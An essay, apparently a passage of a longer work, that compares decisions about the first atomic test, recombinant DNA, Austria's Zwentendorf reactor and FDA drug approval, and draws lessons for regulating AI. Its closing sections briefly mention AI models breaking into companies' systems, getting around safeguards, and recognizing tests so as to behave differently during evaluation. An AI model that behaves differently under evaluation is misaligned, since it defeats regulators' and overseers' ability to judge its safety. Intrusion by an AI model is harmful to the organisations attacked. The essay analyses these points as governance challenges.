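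The report concluded that some more complicated kind of burning could not be ruled out, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi in 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations. The remaining danger was mostly that the physicists had made a mistake, which their calculation couldn't measure. In 1979 the American weapons physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way.

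Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of an atomic explosion destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later. People might reasonably have accepted or refused that gamble during a world war, but nobody outside the project got to choose. There is no known record that the scientists put the question to elected leaders. In Germany, Hitler did hear of a similar danger and disliked it, according to his minister Albert Speer, whose recollection Inside Science quotes.

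The fear that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere was a false alarm, and the physicists had a strong reason to get the answer right, since they would have died too. But the test did cause harm through fallout, which drifted over New Mexico. The Army did not warn people living nearby and told them the flash was an ammunition store exploding. Congress did not extend its compensation program for fallout victims to them until 2025.

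### Scientists, then a city: recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to work with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Part of his plan was to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part. By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources, and the worry spread.

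Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The pause was voluntary and lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

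About 150 people attended the Asilomar conference, almost all of them scientists, and Berg had the final say over the list. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the group lacked the evidence it needed because the experiments that could have measured the danger were among those it had deferred. The scientists decided to resume work under two kinds of containment, secure laboratories and weakened organisms that could not survive outside them. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions.

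The scientists had motives besides concern for the public. On the last evening, lawyers described how courts and labor regulators might treat a laboratory accident. Fredrickson writes that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to show they could finish what they had begun. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted their statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended.

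Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had told the conference in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely by themselves. The public had a say the next year in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment. The council later extended the moratorium.

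The council also asked the city manager to set up a review board. In a letter of August 6, the City of Cambridge (1976) explained why the manager had rejected the two obvious designs. Supporters and opponents sitting together would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. A board of scientists would have been no better, because the dispute had started among scientists and few of them lacked a settled opinion. The manager chose residents instead. They included:

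- a structural engineer
- a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a doctor specializing in infectious diseases
- a businessman who had been mayor
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighborhood committee

The city's health commissioner was the board's first chairman. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) also lists Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University sociologist aligned with Science for the People, as a member, so the board was not entirely neutral. Accounts of its size range from seven to nine members.

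Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God's Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones, with additions such as health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council made almost all the recommendations law in February, and even Vellucci voted for them. The law banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment and created a permanent city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

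The moratorium and the rules held back some research. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city forbade work that the federal rules allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert moved some important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid delay. But the rules also gave companies some certainty. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives favored Cambridge partly because the city had already been through its dispute over the technology, while neighboring towns remained unpredictable. The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler attributes this partly to local rules, though companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

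The dangers that people debated at Asilomar had not appeared 15 years later. The alarm was probably false, because the authorities substantially relaxed the federal rules from the end of 1978 and the feared epidemics still did not follow. But both groups overlooked deliberate misuse. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored people who might alter DNA to do harm.

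### Voters: Austria's nuclear plant

By 1978 Austria had a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf but had not switched it on. Opponents feared an accident and saw no safe way to dispose of the waste. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted the conservative People's Party, the main opposition, to share responsibility for opening the plant. When the party refused, he called a referendum.

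Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* ("The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria") describes a series of expert panels that the government held in 1976 and 1977 to inform the public. Officials expected the panels to calm people's doubts, but opponents filled the halls and presented the experts as spokesmen for the industry. Polls still predicted that voters would clearly approve the plant. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his political opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors.

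On November 5, 1978, 50.47 percent voted against opening the plant, a margin of 29,469 votes. Turnout was 64 percent, so about a third of eligible voters rejected the plant. Bayer thinks party politics decided the outcome. The People's Party told its supporters to follow their consciences instead of asking them to vote yes, and many voters in its strongholds stayed home.

Parliament accepted the result within days and unanimously banned nuclear power that December. Supporters of citizen decisions can fairly cite this as evidence of legitimacy, because the government obeyed a narrow vote it disliked even though the plant was already finished. But public opinion moved back toward opening the plant, and the Social Democrats tried and failed to arrange a second referendum in 1985. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 ended those efforts, and Austria's constitution now prohibits operating a nuclear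 plant, according to *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, an account by the House of Austrian History.

Austrian utilities built a coal-fired power station nearby to replace Zwentendorf. Studies of Germany give a better idea of what such a replacement can cost. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German parliament voted by a large majority to close the country's reactors by the end of 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023. An early version of one study estimated that the closures caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, mostly from coal plants that ran more after the reactors closed (Washington Examiner, *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*). It put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year. The published version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), puts the cost lower,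 at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

Those deaths would be worth accepting only if the reactors were extremely dangerous. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. If closing the reactors causes 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would save lives only if Germany could otherwise expect an accident of that size about every four years. If the closures cause 300 deaths a year, the figure is about every 13 years. Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

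Austrian voters and German legislators therefore seem to have made the mistake that Sunstein describes, fearing a vivid accident more than coal smoke. The legislators had expert advice but compared the two dangers no better than the voters had.

### A regulator: American drugs after thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It left about 10,000 babies with missing or shortened limbs and other severe damage, and many of them died soon after birth. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in Germany in November 1961, after doctors connected it to the injuries.

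The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, objected repeatedly that the evidence was incomplete. British reports of nerve damage in adults led her to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, before she knew that it caused birth defects. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

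Frances Kelsey's objections at the FDA may have spared roughly 5,000 American babies from thalidomide injuries. In West Germany, the drug injured about 5,000 babies during four years on sale, out of roughly 4 million births. Without her objections, Americans could have bought it for about a year before the German withdrawal, and more than 4 million American babies were born in 1961. The estimate assumes the German injury rate, and the number would have been lower if sales had grown slowly. Her objections didn't protect everyone, because Richardson-Merrell had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for trials that the law hardly regulated. At least 17 American babies were injured, some by these samples and some by pills bought abroad.

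In October 1962 Congress passed a stricter law sponsored by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had investigated comic books eight years earlier. It ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The older, weaker law had already kept thalidomide off the market, so the new law's benefits have to be judged on other evidence.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new law had done more harm than good. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used earlier trends to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the drop to it. He found little sign that the law had reduced the share of drugs that didn't work. By his estimate, the loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescription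 drug spending.

Other researchers disputed how much of the drop the law had caused. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly halved the number of new drugs per dollar of American research, which is a large loss but smaller than Peltzman estimated.

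Peltzman also seems to have underestimated the waste. The FDA had outside experts review drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Patients who took one of those instead of a drug that worked lost the benefit of effective treatment as well as their money.

The argument later moved from whether to review drugs to how fast. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and a typical review now takes about half as long. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients had gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from the faster reviews and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew. The loss may be larger, since an FDA scientist estimated that the painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, gave between 88,000 and 140,000 Americans serious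 heart disease. Even so, the results suggest that a regulator can considerably reduce the harm from delay by hiring more people, without lowering its standard of proof.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Likely error | Time taken | What the deciders knew | What they could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic test | None over ignition; a missed chance to protect people from fallout | Three years, while work on the bomb continued | Well-understood physics, but no experiment | Nothing after the explosion |
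| Recombinant DNA | Restriction that was mostly needless, but brief | About seven months for the national pause and again in Cambridge | Very little; research was the only way to learn more | The rules, but not the escape of a dangerous organism |
| Zwentendorf | Probably a needless restriction | Years of argument and a single vote | Some experience with reactors, little attention to coal smoke | The ban, until Chernobyl made repeal politically impossible |
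| American drugs | Thalidomide was a heeded warning; later delays kept out some good drugs and Vioxx got through | 18 months for thalidomide | Trials in patients, which can miss rare or slow harms | The approval, but not the injuries |

Physicists working in secret correctly concluded that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, while Austria's public vote on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant reached the wrong answer. In these cases, the quality of the decision depended less on whether it was made openly than on whether the deciders had studied all the main harms. The physicists studied the ignition risk thoroughly, but other people were exposed to the bomb's radioactive fallout. Austrian voters heard years of argument about reactors but much less about what would replace them.

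The Cambridge board also had better options than the Austrian voters. It could attach conditions, and it used that power to let research start while adding protection for the workers. The Austrians could only accept or reject a finished plant, and Kreisky had tied the vote to his own political future. A licensing agency or citizens' assembly considering an AI model would likewise do better if it could approve a limited release instead of only answering yes or no.

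Kelsey's refusal is the best argument here for making developers supply the evidence. The company could not answer reasonable questions about a smaller danger, so she refused approval, which prevented a disaster she hadn't identified. An AI regulator might likewise prevent an unidentified harm by refusing release when a developer can't explain a few odd test results. But requiring developers to supply this evidence also delays safe products.

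The decisions that people kept revisiting turned out better than the one they made permanent. Federal authorities relaxed the DNA rules as experiments showed that the common laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause epidemics. The FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects after it approves a drug. AI has few comparable records. August points out that the European Union's AI Act does not count a near miss, in which a system misbehaves but hurts nobody, as a serious incident that companies must report.

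### Where the comparison with AI fails

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, compares the risk from AI to the risks from nuclear technology and recombinant DNA, and judges that the Asilomar measures were effective. Scientists observed the pause, but nobody can show that it prevented any harm. According to a study Eden cites, the main difference is that the dangers discussed at Asilomar were immediate, while human-level AI seemed at least fifteen years away. That difference has largely disappeared, since AI models were breaking into real companies' systems in 2026.

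The pause of 1974 was also easier to arrange than a pause in AI would be. Berg's colleagues worked in a small field where people knew one another, nobody was yet selling products made with the technique, and most American laboratories depended on NIH money. Companies that took no NIH money could ignore its rules. AI developers raise their own money and compete for customers, so no single funder could make them keep a promise to wait.

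Before the weapon test, the physicists had to answer one question about one kind of explosion, which was whether it would ignite the air, and the laws of physics were not going to change afterwards. An AI developer has to assess the danger of every new model, and no established theory sets an upper limit on what a model might do. The danger of igniting the air was over within moments of the test, but a model that has been safe for a month may become dangerous when someone gives it new tools or finds a way around its safeguards.

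Cambridge could inspect Harvard's laboratory because it was in the city, and the people who made the rules lived near the drains that might have carried the bacteria. Laboratory work could still escape a city's rules, as Gilbert's trip to Britain shows, but he had to travel and find another secure building. By contrast, an AI company can serve users in Cambridge from a data center in another state, and anyone can download open weights from abroad. A city could restrict what its own schools and offices use, but it could do little to protect its residents from a model that someone else runs.

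Because drugs do not act on their own, thalidomide could harm only the people who took it and the children they were carrying, and a company could limit a trial to a few hundred volunteers. An AI model can harm strangers while it is being tested, as Hugging Face discovered. A drug also has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, whereas some AI models can recognize tests and behave differently in them. A regulator could therefore follow the FDA's procedure exactly and still approve a model based on behavior it shows only during tests.
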